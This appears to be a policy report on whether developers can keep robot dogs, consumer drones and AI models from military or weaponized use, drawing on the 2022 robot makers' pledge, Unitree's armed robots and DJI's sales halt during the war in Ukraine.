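# Can Developers Stop Their Robots and AI Models from Being Used as Weapons?

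## What counts as arming a product, and where a developer can intervene

Makers of robot dogs, small drones and AI models sell or give away products with ordinary civilian uses, such as inspecting a factory, filming a race or summarising a contract. Armed forces have found uses for all of them. Some makers have tried to keep their products out of weapons by making public promises, turning customers away, putting limits in the product's software, cutting off live services, writing prohibitions into licences, or training AI models to refuse certain requests. Governments sometimes also require a licence for exports.

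Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the war in Ukraine. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, reports that commercial drones are everywhere over the front lines there. But arguments about the subject often get confused over what words mean. For example, a company can truthfully say that nobody has armed its product while an army uses that product every day.

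### The products and their makers

A general-purpose robot, such as a robot dog, a humanoid or a camera drone, is a mobile machine that its maker sells for many civilian tasks. In a 2022 open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, ANYbotics and five other robot makers used the term for much the same machines, those that are widely available to the public and can go where people live and work.

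The developer is the company or project that makes the robot, software or model. A shop that resells a drone is not its developer, and neither is a soldier who straps something to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system. The narrower sense suits questions of control better because it distinguishes the original maker from everyone who changes the product later. "Downstream" refers to whatever happens to a product after the developer has sold or released it.

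AI models reach users in two main ways. A hosted model runs under the provider's control, and people send it requests through an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. One common change is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. This can add abilities, but it can also remove refusals. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can take down its own copy, but a determined user will find another.

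A dual-use item is a product or technology with both civilian and military uses. That covers so many things that the law has to narrow it. Under the EU regulation, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exporters need a licence for items on a published list, which includes electronics, sensors, lasers and navigation equipment. An unlisted item needs a licence only in particular cases, for instance if the buyer intends it for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Civilian software can also be adapted for military use. Staff at the American drone maker Skydio said the company first wrote its tracking software to follow athletes and later adapted it for the military, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank.

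### From military use to arming

Military use means any use by armed forces, including scouting, planning and training as well as shooting. Arming, or weaponization, is narrower and means fitting a product with a weapon or making it part of a system that aims, guides or delivers one. Five cases show how the two differ.

Military use of a language model for office work, such as answering staff questions, is the case furthest from a weapon and does not count as arming the model. The Pentagon runs a platform called GenAI.mil, where troops and civilian staff can use commercial models on unclassified work. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform already had 1.7 million users when the department announced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok for it. OpenAI says the intended tasks include summarising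 policy documents, drafting contracting material and generating internal reports. Officials of both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

Camera drones used for scouting are harder to classify. Ukrainian troops fly the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone, on short, low reconnaissance flights. A Mavic that only films a treeline is in military use but not armed. Once its operator uses the picture to correct artillery fire, the drone is helping to aim a gun, so on the definition above it is armed, even though it carries only a camera. It can switch between these uses within one flight, with no change to its hardware. The case matters because CNAS ranks gathering intelligence and finding targets above drone strikes in their effect on the war.

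A drone that drops a grenade is armed by any definition, and the change that arms it can be very small. Ukraine relies heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. According to CSIS, an explosive charge turns an FPV into a flying bomb and a release mechanism turns it into a bomber, while added sensors let it scout and relay equipment lets it pass on signals. The maker of the airframe may ship an identical product in all four cases. Irregular forces have also used drones in several roles. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, Islamic State was carrying out an estimated 60 to 100 drone attacks a month in 2017, and it used the aircraft to coordinate fighters as well as to drop munitions.

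The Chinese army brought both armed and reconnaissance robot dogs to its joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. CNN (2024), describing state television footage, reported that a remotely operated dog with an automatic rifle on its back led infantry into a simulated building. Janes reported that another dog, weighing about 15 kg, could send reconnaissance footage to command posts in real time.

In the last case, nothing is attached to the product. A vision model is software that finds objects in pictures, and Ukrainian firms use such models to steer a drone over the final stretch to its target. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and selects it. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the aircraft, so the drone keeps going if jamming cuts the radio link. Most of the algorithms that do this in Ukraine derive from free open-source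 models, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* names YOLOv8 as one of the free programs in use. CSIS estimates that this guidance raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the figure should be treated with some care because the study draws on interviews with the soldiers and manufacturers involved. A definition of arming limited to attached weapons would miss this case, which may have the largest effect per dollar, since one Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

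### From design to use

A physical product is designed, sold, often resold, sometimes modified, and then used. Each kind of control applies at a particular stage.

| Control | Where it enters | When it takes effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Before any sale | In the developer's own later decisions | The developer keeping its word |
| Refusal to sell | First sale, or resale if distributors cooperate | Before handover | Knowing who the buyer is and whom the buyer supplies |
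| Built-in restriction | Design, and later software updates | Whenever the device runs | The user leaving the software intact |
| Live service | Design, if the product needs a connection or account | During use | Telling one user's device or account from another's |
| Licence terms | Sale or release | After a breach | Finding the user, and a court that can reach them |
| Safeguards in a model | Training | At each request | The user being unable to remove them |
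| State export licence | The border | Before shipment | A true account of the end user and end use |

Built-in restrictions usually sit in firmware, the software that runs a device's hardware. The usual example is geofencing, in which a drone checks its position against a list of areas and will not fly in them. A whitelist does the opposite and allows service only for approved devices or users. The export licence is the only control in the table that a government operates. In the EU, an applicant must tell the authorities who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for, and must keep records for five years.

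The hardest stage to trace is between a product's first sale and its use. Unitree, a Chinese maker of low-cost robot dogs, has said that it does not sell to China's military, yet army footage has shown its robots armed with rifles. The risk-analysis firm Kharon reviewed procurement records and could not establish how the army got them, but it found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of an exercise with two armed Unitree dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher. State media credited the demonstration to students, teachers and a military training team. A college that orders robot dogs looks like an ordinary customer, and its order need not reveal any plan to arm them.

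With software, there may be no sale to refuse, since a drone company can download a free vision model and adapt it without ever dealing with the developer. But users of a hosted model never receive the model itself, so the provider has a chance to refuse each request. The military version of ChatGPT runs in government cloud infrastructure, separate from the commercial service. How much a provider can see or stop in such a setting depends on its agreement with the customer.

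### Three conditions for preventing a use

A control prevents a use if the developer learns of the use and can still act after handover, and if the user has no ready substitute. This test applies to all of these different controls. It is original to this report, although two of its parts closely resemble concepts in export law.

It is difficult for a developer to learn how its product is used when the buyer is not the user. CNAS found that volunteer networks in Ukraine have bought, modified and built drones for troops on both sides, so a shop may see only a civilian customer. US export law also depends partly on what the seller knows. The Commerce Department's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires exporters of certain listed items to get a licence only if they have "knowledge" that the item is meant for a military end use in China or four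 other named countries. Automatic restrictions can partly avoid the problem, since a geofence works on the drone's position and the company doesn't have to know who is flying it.

The power to act after handover matters because a buyer the developer refuses may find the same machine at a reseller the following week. A developer that can disable a device, close an account or withhold a connection can still intervene at that point, but one that has shipped a machine without remote controls or published a file cannot, even if it learns how the product is being used.

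The condition about substitutes depends more on the market than on the product. A substitute is another product or route that gives a refused user much the same capability, including a second-hand unit of the refused product. US law has a similar test, called foreign availability. Under the federal regulations published on eCFR, officials assess whether an item is available from a non-US source, in comparable quality, and in large enough quantity to make the control ineffective. The criteria don't include price, but price matters a lot here. Unitree sells robot dogs for under $3,000, while Spot, from the American firm Boston Dynamics, costs about $75,000. A buyer whom Boston Dynamics refuses can turn to a cheaper, though less capable, machine, but switching from Unitree to Spot takes a much larger budget. The closest idea in AI is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that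 a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that many small increases can still add up to a large one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company makes robot dogs, and 100 military buyers each want one to arm. The company refuses 80 of them but fails to spot the other 20, who buy as normal. Of the 80 refused, 72 get a robot dog through a reseller, through a front company or from a rival, and the other eight go without.

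Write r for the share of military buyers refused and s for the share of those refused who find another route. The share of uses prevented is then

r × (1 − s) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08.

So a maker that refuses 80% of its military buyers prevents 8% of the uses. Even a perfect screen, with r = 1, would prevent only 10%, because screening can prevent at most 1 − s of the uses. Refusing another ten of every hundred military buyers would add one percentage point, while cutting s from 0.9 to 0.8 would add eight. A developer in this position would gain far more from closing other routes, such as by binding its distributors or getting rivals to refuse as well, than from vetting its own customers more strictly.

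The formula assumes that every buyer wants one robot for one use and that s is fixed, though s would probably fall if several makers refused at once. It also leaves out time, money, and which buyers end up without a robot. Because of these omissions, it misses three outcomes that are easy to mistake for prevention.

**Delay.** Suppose half of the refused buyers have found another route after three months, and nine-tenths after a year. A count at three months would show 40 uses prevented, but a count at one year would show only eight, because the other 32 were merely delayed. Delay can matter a great deal in a war, where a few months may decide a campaign, but any figure for uses prevented needs to include the time of the count.

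**Higher cost.** The 72 who got their robots elsewhere may have paid more. If the price rises from $3,000 to $4,000, an army unit with $12,000 to spend can buy three robot dogs instead of four, which prevents one use in four. A ministry with money to spare would pay the higher price and buy as many as before.

**Choosing who is supplied.** Suppose the 100 buyers are split equally between two armies at war with each other, and the company refuses 40 on each side. The first army has a friendly neighbour with a robot industry, and all 40 of its refused buyers find another route. Only 32 of the second army's do. The refusals still prevent eight uses in total, but all eight would have been the second army's, so a policy that treated both armies alike has favoured the first. A maker can also favour one army on purpose, by selling to it and refusing its enemy. The advantage may not last. Ukraine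 pioneered the use of racing drones as flying bombs, and CNAS records that Russian forces had copied the idea in time to use it against the Ukrainian counteroffensive of summer 2023.

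## Public pledges by robot makers

A company can make a promise without changing its product or refusing an order. The best-known promise about armed robots is the open letter of October 2022, which six organisations signed: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They were mainly concerned with a small number of people who had publicised home-made attempts to arm commercial robots, rather than with armies, and they feared that weaponized robots would damage public trust in the technology. Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, made the same point in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, and added that the industry needed laws against misuse.

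### What the signatories promised

ANYbotics and the other signatories each promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that enables them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. This is the firmest clause in their published text, and it has no qualifier such as "where practical". But it covers only that class of robot, so a signatory could design a separate machine for an army and still comply with the wording. The signatories also did not define "support". Writing the control software for a rifle mount clearly counts, but selling spare batteries to a unit that has already fitted the mount might be ordinary trade.

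The robot makers also had a narrow idea of weaponization. In their letter, they wrote of adding weapons to robots and attaching weaponry to them. The letter doesn't seem to cover a robot dog that sends pictures back to an artillery crew, because the robot has no weapon attached, even though helping to aim a gun is arming in the wider sense.

The promise to screen customers is much weaker. The companies said they would carefully review what customers intended to do with the robots "when possible". Nobody outside a company can tell when a review was possible, and reviewing one customer's intentions does not cover anyone who later buys the robot from that customer. The companies also promised only to explore technical features that might reduce the risk, without naming any or setting a date.

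The signatories said they were not objecting to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. These words fit a narrow reading better than a broad one. On the narrow reading, the companies did not object to the tanks, missiles and police equipment that governments already owned, but they still would not arm their own general-purpose robots for anyone. The broad reading would excuse any robot an army uses. No clause rules out selling unarmed robots to an army.

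The letter provides for no auditor and no penalty. It does not require a company to tell anyone when it learns that someone has armed its robot, and it has no procedure for removing a signatory that breaks the promise. The companies conceded that their commitment alone was not enough. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and other robot makers to sign similar pledges, which is the only part of the letter that would make substitutes harder to find.

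### The laws they asked for

Massachusetts, the home state of Boston Dynamics, has come close to passing such a law. Legislators there began filing similar bills before the letter and have done so in every session since 2017, according to Young, in *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill*. Wessling (2023) reported in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots* that Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a version in 2023 that Boston Dynamics supported. The state's senators put a similar ban into an economic development package in 2024, but negotiators removed it from the final deal. The source for the 2024 ban is Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026), a local news summary written with AI assistance, so it deserves some caution.

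In July 2025 a Boston Dynamics lawyer and representatives of two robotics industry groups testified for the next version of the bill, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The Massachusetts House passed its own version, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The Senate's version was still in committee at the end of June, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's official record for *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). The Massachusetts proposal was not yet law on 20 July, when the law firm Mintz (2026) called it the most developed in the United States. California's legislature had gone further, passing a bill unanimously in both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

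The House bill would supply the penalty that the letter lacks. Making, modifying, selling, possessing or operating a robot with a mounted weapon would become a crime. Offenders would face a mandatory prison sentence of between 18 months and five years, and more for a repeat offence, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Hoodline reported that people harmed by an armed robot could also sue.

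But the bill would exempt the US military, the Massachusetts National Guard and some defence contractors, and police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or against an imminent threat. Like the letter, the bill is aimed at private individuals who arm robots. Its supporters pointed to a case in Phoenix, where a teenager pleaded guilty to planning an attack with a drone carrying explosives. A law like this could deter similar plots or let police act before an attack, but it would not restrain any army, American or foreign.

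### Unitree's record

Of the six signatories, Unitree has had the most to explain. Wang Xingxing, an engineer who had briefly worked for the drone maker DJI, founded the company in Hangzhou in 2016. By 2023 it held more than 60% of the world market for robot dogs by units, according to the policy analyst Charles Sun in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (2026). With Unitree's signature, the letter nominally covered most of that market.

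The first public trouble came in August 2022, two months before Unitree signed, when the Russian news agency RIA Novosti filmed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at an arms fair in Moscow. The robot was covered in a black suit but looked very much like Unitree's Go1. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, co-founder Chen Li said that Unitree had not known of any such use and did not support military applications. The company blamed resellers and said it could not trace where the robot had come from. Unitree had therefore already admitted that it could not track robots sold through resellers when it promised in October to review its customers' plans.

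In September 2023 US Marines fixed a rocket launcher to a Go1 to fire it remotely, according to Reuters reporter Michael Martina in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (2026). Earlier that month the US Army had obtained a waiver from buy-American rules to buy two of the newer Go2 model, but Martina could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. The Wire China, a news magazine, found spending records showing that the Army had earmarked more than $60,000 since 2023 to buy four Unitree dogs from the company's American distributors. One of the Army's waivers described the robot as useful for laboratory research, which is a military use but does not involve arming the robot.

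The robot dog that carried a rifle at China's exercise with Cambodia in May 2024 was a Unitree B1. Kharon reported that a Chinese soldier told state television it could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets. The B1 is not one of Unitree's very cheap models. Martina gives a US list price of under $100,000 for the B series, against $1,600 for a Go2. Unitree's price advantage over Boston Dynamics may therefore be much smaller for machines that can carry a rifle and keep their balance than for the companies' entry-level models.

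But the Go2 can also carry a rifle. In April 2025 the Chinese army released a video titled *The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come*, in which a robot dog runs beside soldiers, fires a rifle and hits a target. A close-up shows the Go2 logo. Three months later, during the drill at the Chongqing vocational college, one Unitree dog launched a rocket across an athletics field and set a target on fire.

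According to Sun, Unitree responded in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian robotics company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. If that is true, Unitree kept its promise about its own conduct, but the statement does not show whether it kept its promise to review its customers.

The most recent report concerns the AS2-W, a Unitree robot with wheels on its four legs. *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version appeared in joint military drills a few weeks before the model's launch. This is weaker evidence than the state television footage because it comes from a consumer technology site, whose headline places the drills in Mongolia while its summary places them near Mongolia.

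All of these cases are exercises, demonstrations or publicity. Analysts told Kharon that robot dogs probably have limited use on a battlefield for now, and Martina found that armies have not yet deployed walking robots widely. The pledge's failure has therefore done less harm so far than the failures with small drones in Ukraine, and nobody knows how Unitree would behave if an army wanted thousands of its robots for a war.

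### Who bought the robots

If Unitree did not sell its robots to the army, someone else must have passed them on, most likely universities. Kharon cites a report by the Chinese news outlet WallStreetCN that nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over five years. Kharon itself found that at least eight buyers held licences for classified defence work. That would be about a quarter of WallStreetCN's total, though the two counts cover slightly different years. At least five of the university customers were on American or Canadian export control lists.

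Some of these buyers have open ties to the arms industry. Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics belong to the Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of universities that train and supply researchers for Chinese arms makers. Another buyer, North University of China, is nicknamed the "First School for People's Ordnance". In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, the university gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". That stated purpose was a strong reason for a customer review. It is not known whether Unitree carried one out or ever saw the documents.

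Other purchases are more ambiguous. In March 2025 Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products, including ten humanoid robots. The university said it bought them for research and student training, which may well be true.

Unitree's filing for its stock market listing shows that 73.6% of its revenue from humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2025 came from what it calls research and education, Sun reports. Humanoids made up more than half of the company's total revenue that year, according to Kharon, so research and education buyers of humanoids brought in more than a third of all revenue. If Unitree refused to sell to universities whenever it had doubts about them, it would put a large part of its business at risk.

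The 73.6% figure is limited evidence about arming because it covers humanoids, while the armed machines in the videos were robot dogs. As Sun reports it, the figure also combines weapons laboratories with every other department that wants a robot for teaching.

Chinese military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, have published tenders seeking support services for robot dogs through firms that include Unitree, according to *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026). The memo was written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. A tender is only a buyer's request, so it does not show that Unitree signed a contract or delivered anything. The public record therefore documents armed Unitree robots in the army's possession and sales to universities that work for the army, but no sale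 from Unitree to the army.

More evidence may never come out, because in March 2025 China introduced new rules on what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the army's use of its robots, it could not disclose this without breaking the law. If Wang is right, a stricter letter that required companies to report armed robots would have forced Unitree to break either its pledge or Chinese law.

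### Military-civil fusion and the question of consent

China's policy of military-civil fusion directs civilian companies, universities and investors to help modernise the armed forces. The Pentagon says the policy gives the army access to technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US government updates 1260H list of Chinese military companies*. Singleton and colleagues argue that the policy lets the army find and adapt commercial products faster than it could through ordinary defence procurement.

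Sun thinks Unitree is more or less telling the truth, and that this is the problem, because its products ended up in military use without anyone ordering the company to work for the army. The central government gave Unitree a status that brings tax breaks and cheaper finance. Its home city, Hangzhou, named it one of six favoured technology firms in January 2025. Universities then bought its robots. Many Chinese universities do classified weapons research, and over 150 had credentials for it by 2017. In November 2025, a ministry appointed Wang Xingxing vice chair of a committee on humanoid robot standards, and the committee's members include part of a state defence conglomerate. At each step, Sun argues, Unitree only had to accept an attractive offer.

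If Sun's theory is right, the Chinese army doesn't need the company to do anything, so a pledge that limits only the company's own actions can do very little in China.

Some of the evidence supports Sun's argument. Unitree depends on the state, which rescued it with emergency funding in 2017, according to a government document that Kharon reviewed. The university channel is also well documented. But other parts of the argument are weaker than Sun suggests.

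Neither the standards committee nor the Hangzhou title can explain how the army got its early robots, because both came after the armed B1 appeared on television in May 2024. The committee also came after the army's Go2 video of April 2025.

Unitree received 75.9 million yuan in tax incentives in the first nine months of 2025, roughly 6.6% of its revenue of about 1.15 billion yuan over the same period. That is hardly enough to determine how the company behaves. Most of these are general incentives for research and high technology. Sun acknowledges that the United States has some too, but argues that China's arrive earlier and more automatically.

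Chinese state support probably helps to explain why Unitree's robots are so cheap and plentiful, and why defence universities buy so many of them, but it isn't needed to explain why a soldier puts a weapon on one. The exhibitors in Moscow and the US Marines both seem to have armed a Go1, and no Chinese incentive led them to do it. They needed only a capable robot on open sale.

Military money has also shaped the American industry. From 2010 to 2020, the US Army funded a robotics research alliance whose members included Boston Dynamics. Unitree drew on that research for its most successful robot dogs, according to three researchers and a former official who spoke to Martina. He found nothing underhanded in this, since the researchers had published their findings openly. But open publication meant that the Army had no more control over where its research went than Unitree claims to have over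 its robots.

Sun also read all 364 pages of Unitree's prospectus, found no mention of defence or the army, and concluded that "the absence is itself the evidence." But a company might leave out any mention of the military either because it had no military business or because it was hiding some. Sun would presumably have treated a mention of the army as evidence too.

Nothing in the record shows that Unitree consented to the arming of its robots. But after promising to look carefully at what its customers intended, it chose to sell to universities whose weapons work was public knowledge. Wang wrote in his 2016 master's thesis that his findings might have uses in defence and security, among other fields. That is weak evidence of intent, since students often list every application they can think of, but it suggests that military interest was no surprise to him. Sun's theory best explains why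 refusing such customers would be expensive for a Chinese company, but it doesn't show that refusing them was impossible.

### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of "Chinese Military Companies", under the company's formal name, Hangzhou Yushu Technology. The Pentagon had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it at once without explanation, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Sun's essay, from April, treats the February listing as if it still stood. The listing in effect is the June one, which Martina described as being in place in mid-August.

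The Pentagon called Unitree a contributor to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The legal definition includes such contributors, so being on the list does not mean that the Pentagon has proof of sales to the Chinese army.

Listing mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with a listed company. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy a listed company's goods through third parties, although WilmerHale notes an exception for components. The second rule matters more for Unitree, because the US Army bought through distributors. Private American customers can still buy from listed companies, and The Wire China notes that these companies can still operate in the United States. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission went further and banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid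 and quadruped robots.

None of this makes it harder for the Chinese army to get a Go2. The listing will probably stop American soldiers from arming Unitree's robots long before it stops Chinese soldiers. It also seems unlikely to have worked as a punishment that deters other companies. In August 2026, two months after the listing, Unitree was about to join the Shanghai stock exchange at a value of about $9 billion, and investors were eager to buy shares.

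### Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics and purpose-built weapons

Boston Dynamics looks much better by comparison. Around 2015 it built a giant four-legged robot for the US armed forces, but the robot never got beyond the experimental stage, partly because it was too noisy, according to The Star's *China's robotic dog can shoot like a pro* (2024). Its later robot, Spot, is a civilian product. Since signing the letter, the company has also lobbied for a Massachusetts bill that could send its own customers to prison for arming a Spot, which is stronger evidence of its commitment than a signature. It also has a commercial motive, since its statement on the bill said the law would bring stability to an emerging market.

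The two companies' records don't show whether the pledge worked for Boston Dynamics and failed for Unitree, because their robots also differ in price and number sold. Boston Dynamics sells an expensive robot in a country where soldiers can buy a military model instead. Unitree sold 18,000 robot dogs in 2025 alone, and with that many in circulation, some would probably have ended up with weapons on them however sincere the company was.

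Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the letter, is the American alternative for military buyers. Its co-founder Gavin Kenneally worked on the Army-funded research before going into business. According to Martina, the company has delivered roughly 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots. Most of the buyers are armed forces and government agencies, which use them to keep watch and to search difficult places. The first buyer was the command in charge of the Navy SEALs. A Vision 60 costs more than $165,000, over twice the price of a Spot. An American unit that Boston Dynamics turned away could therefore buy from Ghost Robotics instead, though at a higher price, which would probably matter little to a special forces unit.

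China's army has an alternative to civilian robots that does not depend on their makers' cooperation. A subsidiary of one of the country's largest state-owned defence groups designed the Robot Wolf as a weapon, and state television showed it in urban warfare drills in March 2026. It can carry small missiles and grenade launchers, and it reportedly identifies and aims at targets by itself, leaving the final decision to fire to a person. Kharon found an indirect link between this robot and Unitree. In early 2026 a transport data firm signed a cooperation agreement with the Robot Wolf's maker, and a month later it released a firefighting robot dog together with Unitree. This link does not show that Unitree helped to build the weapon.

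Other armies may soon be able to buy something similar. At an arms show in Riyadh in February 2026, a Chinese firm with state links presented a robot dog that carries four anti-tank missiles and is meant for export, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a commentary by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The Chinese army, then, must almost always be able to find another route when a seller refuses it. If Unitree had screened its customers perfectly from October 2022, the army might have started its experiments later, since Kharon dates the Robot Wolf's first parades to 2025, a year after the armed B1 appeared in Cambodia. But other Chinese firms also make robot dogs, so even that delay might have been short.

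A private individual planning an attack cannot order a Robot Wolf and has far less money and engineering help than an army. Robot makers could stop some of these people by reviewing their customers, at least if resellers took part. The signatories began with the aim of stopping such individuals, which is much narrower than keeping robots out of war.

### The case for pledges

The best argument for a pledge is that it binds the people who know the robot best. A maker's engineers can adjust the balance software for a rifle's recoil or connect the trigger to the operator's controls, while an outsider has to work out how to do these things without the source code. If the maker refuses to help, arming the robot should take longer and work less well. The difference may be modest, since the Chongqing college armed a robot without the maker's help, though with some from the military. But the college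 only demonstrated its robot on a sports field, and a weapon that soldiers can rely on is presumably much harder to build without the maker.

A pledge also gives outsiders a standard to apply. Kharon, Martina and Sun all judge Unitree by the letter it signed, and the company has had to explain itself in a way that Ghost Robotics, which promised nothing, has not. Norms often begin this way, when some people break a promise and others criticize them for it. The pledge also gave its signatories a reason to work for legislation. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and the robotics industry, which do not always want the same things, ended up supporting the same bill.

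Boston Dynamics' promise seems worth keeping as a matter of conscience, whatever the Chinese army does, but that is no reason to expect fewer armed robots. An engineer can reasonably refuse to build weapons even if somebody else will build them anyway, just as a doctor can refuse to take part in an execution that will happen regardless.

The norm would be stronger if outsiders could check whether companies followed it. Signatories could publish how many orders they had refused and why, let an independent reviewer see their sales records, or agree to stop supplying any distributor whose robots were found with weapons on them. Chinese secrecy rules might prevent Unitree from doing some of this, but they would not stop it from turning down an order from a university that said it wanted the robots for weapons research.

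## Refusing to sell and binding distributors

A maker that wants to keep its products away from armies can turn down military customers. If it sells through shops and dealers, it also has to make them promise to do the same, and it has to stop supplying any that break the promise. Dealers matter more than the maker's own sales staff because they meet most of the customers. DJI, a Shenzhen company and the world's largest drone maker, has tried all of this while two armies at war were competing for its products.

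### DJI's terms

On 21 April 2022, DJI (2022) published a policy stating that it would not sell its products for military use, help anyone adapt them for it, or service any it found in military use. Its distributors and resellers had agreed not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" a military use, and understood that DJI would drop them if they could not keep this commitment. A company spokesperson told Defense News (2023) that distributors and resellers must also periodically certify that they comply.

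The word "clearly" allows many sales, because a volunteer who buys ten drones for a brigade need not mention the brigade. The shop also has little reason to ask, because the answer could only lose it the sale. A certificate is only the distributor's own assurance, and DJI did not promise to audit anyone.

By November, DJI (2022) was describing a narrower ban in a reply to the Pentagon, which had just put it on the list of Chinese military companies. DJI had replaced the word "military", which it used in April, with "combat". Directing artillery is combat on any reasonable reading, so the change makes little difference at the front. But the ban arguably no longer excludes an army's flying school or mapping unit.

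### The 2022 halt

In March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to DJI's chief executive, Frank Wang. He alleged that Russian forces were using DJI products to guide missiles and kill civilians, and asked the company to block the drones. Bateman reports in *Drone maker DJI halts sales in Russia and Ukraine citing anti-war stance* that DJI rejected the charge but admitted knowing of footage that appeared to show the Russian military using DJI drones.

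MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics chain, acted before DJI did. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) reported that the chain took DJI products off its shelves on 25 March and called this "a clear signal" of its values. MediaMarkt was reacting to persistent Twitter rumours that DJI was still supplying Russia, according to *MediaMarkt makes DJI drones available again (+update)* (DroneXL, 2022). But on 7 April it decided to sell DJI products again, two weeks before DJI published its policy and almost three weeks before DJI stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine. The boycott therefore ended without any visible concession, though fear of another one may still have influenced DJI.

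On 26 April DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. The only reason it gave in its announcement was that it was reassessing "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DJI, 2022). Its spokespeople added that the company was making a statement about its principles and not about any country, and one told Bateman that the review covered export control laws. Western governments had imposed sanctions on Russia but not on Ukraine, so legal caution can explain only the suspension in Russia, while a wish to look neutral would explain the suspension in both countries.

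It was still an unusual step for a Chinese company. Gordon called DJI the first to publicly pull out of Russia after the invasion, and the ride-hailing firm Didi had quickly reversed its own decision to leave.

Taras Troiak, who chaired a federation of Ukrainian drone owners, doubted that DJI's pause in operations would stop the Russian army. He told the BBC, in *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine*, that shops might run out of stock in a few months, but that people could easily smuggle more drones into Russia from China. He also objected to treating both countries alike when Ukraine was defending itself.

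### How drones kept reaching Russia

Troiak was largely right. In the year after the invasion, China sold Russia more than $12 million worth of drones and drone parts, according to customs data in *As War in Ukraine Grinds On, China Helps Refill Russian Drone Supplies* (Mozur, Krolik and Bradsher, 2023). Nearly 70 exporters shipped 26 brands, often through small middlemen, and DJI's products made up almost half of the total. At $2,000 each, DJI's share would pay for up to 3,000 drones. The true number was probably higher, because the customs data don't include drones that arrived unofficially through countries such as Kazakhstan and Belarus, or that people bought in ordinary shops abroad.

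These figures do not prove that DJI broke its word, because they cover a year that includes two months before the halt. But Mozur and colleagues traced some of the sales to a DJI subsidiary, iFlight Technology. DJI replied that it could find no record of direct sales to Russia after 16 April 2022.

The best test of DJI's distributor terms is the case of Aeromotus, a dealer in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Treasury announced sanctions against Aeromotus in April 2023. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Russian Financial Facilitators and Sanctions Evaders Around the World* (2023), Aeromotus had sent several shipments of DJI equipment, including quadcopters, to Russian importers since the start of the war. The Treasury called it an authorised dealer. DJI replied that it had done no business with Aeromotus since December 2022 and that its contracts forbade dealers to sell to Russia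 or Ukraine.

DJI and the dealer had therefore stopped working together before the sanctions, which suggests that DJI's threat to drop dealers was serious. But DJI did not say why, and about eight months had passed since the halt, long enough for a dealer to ship many small drones.

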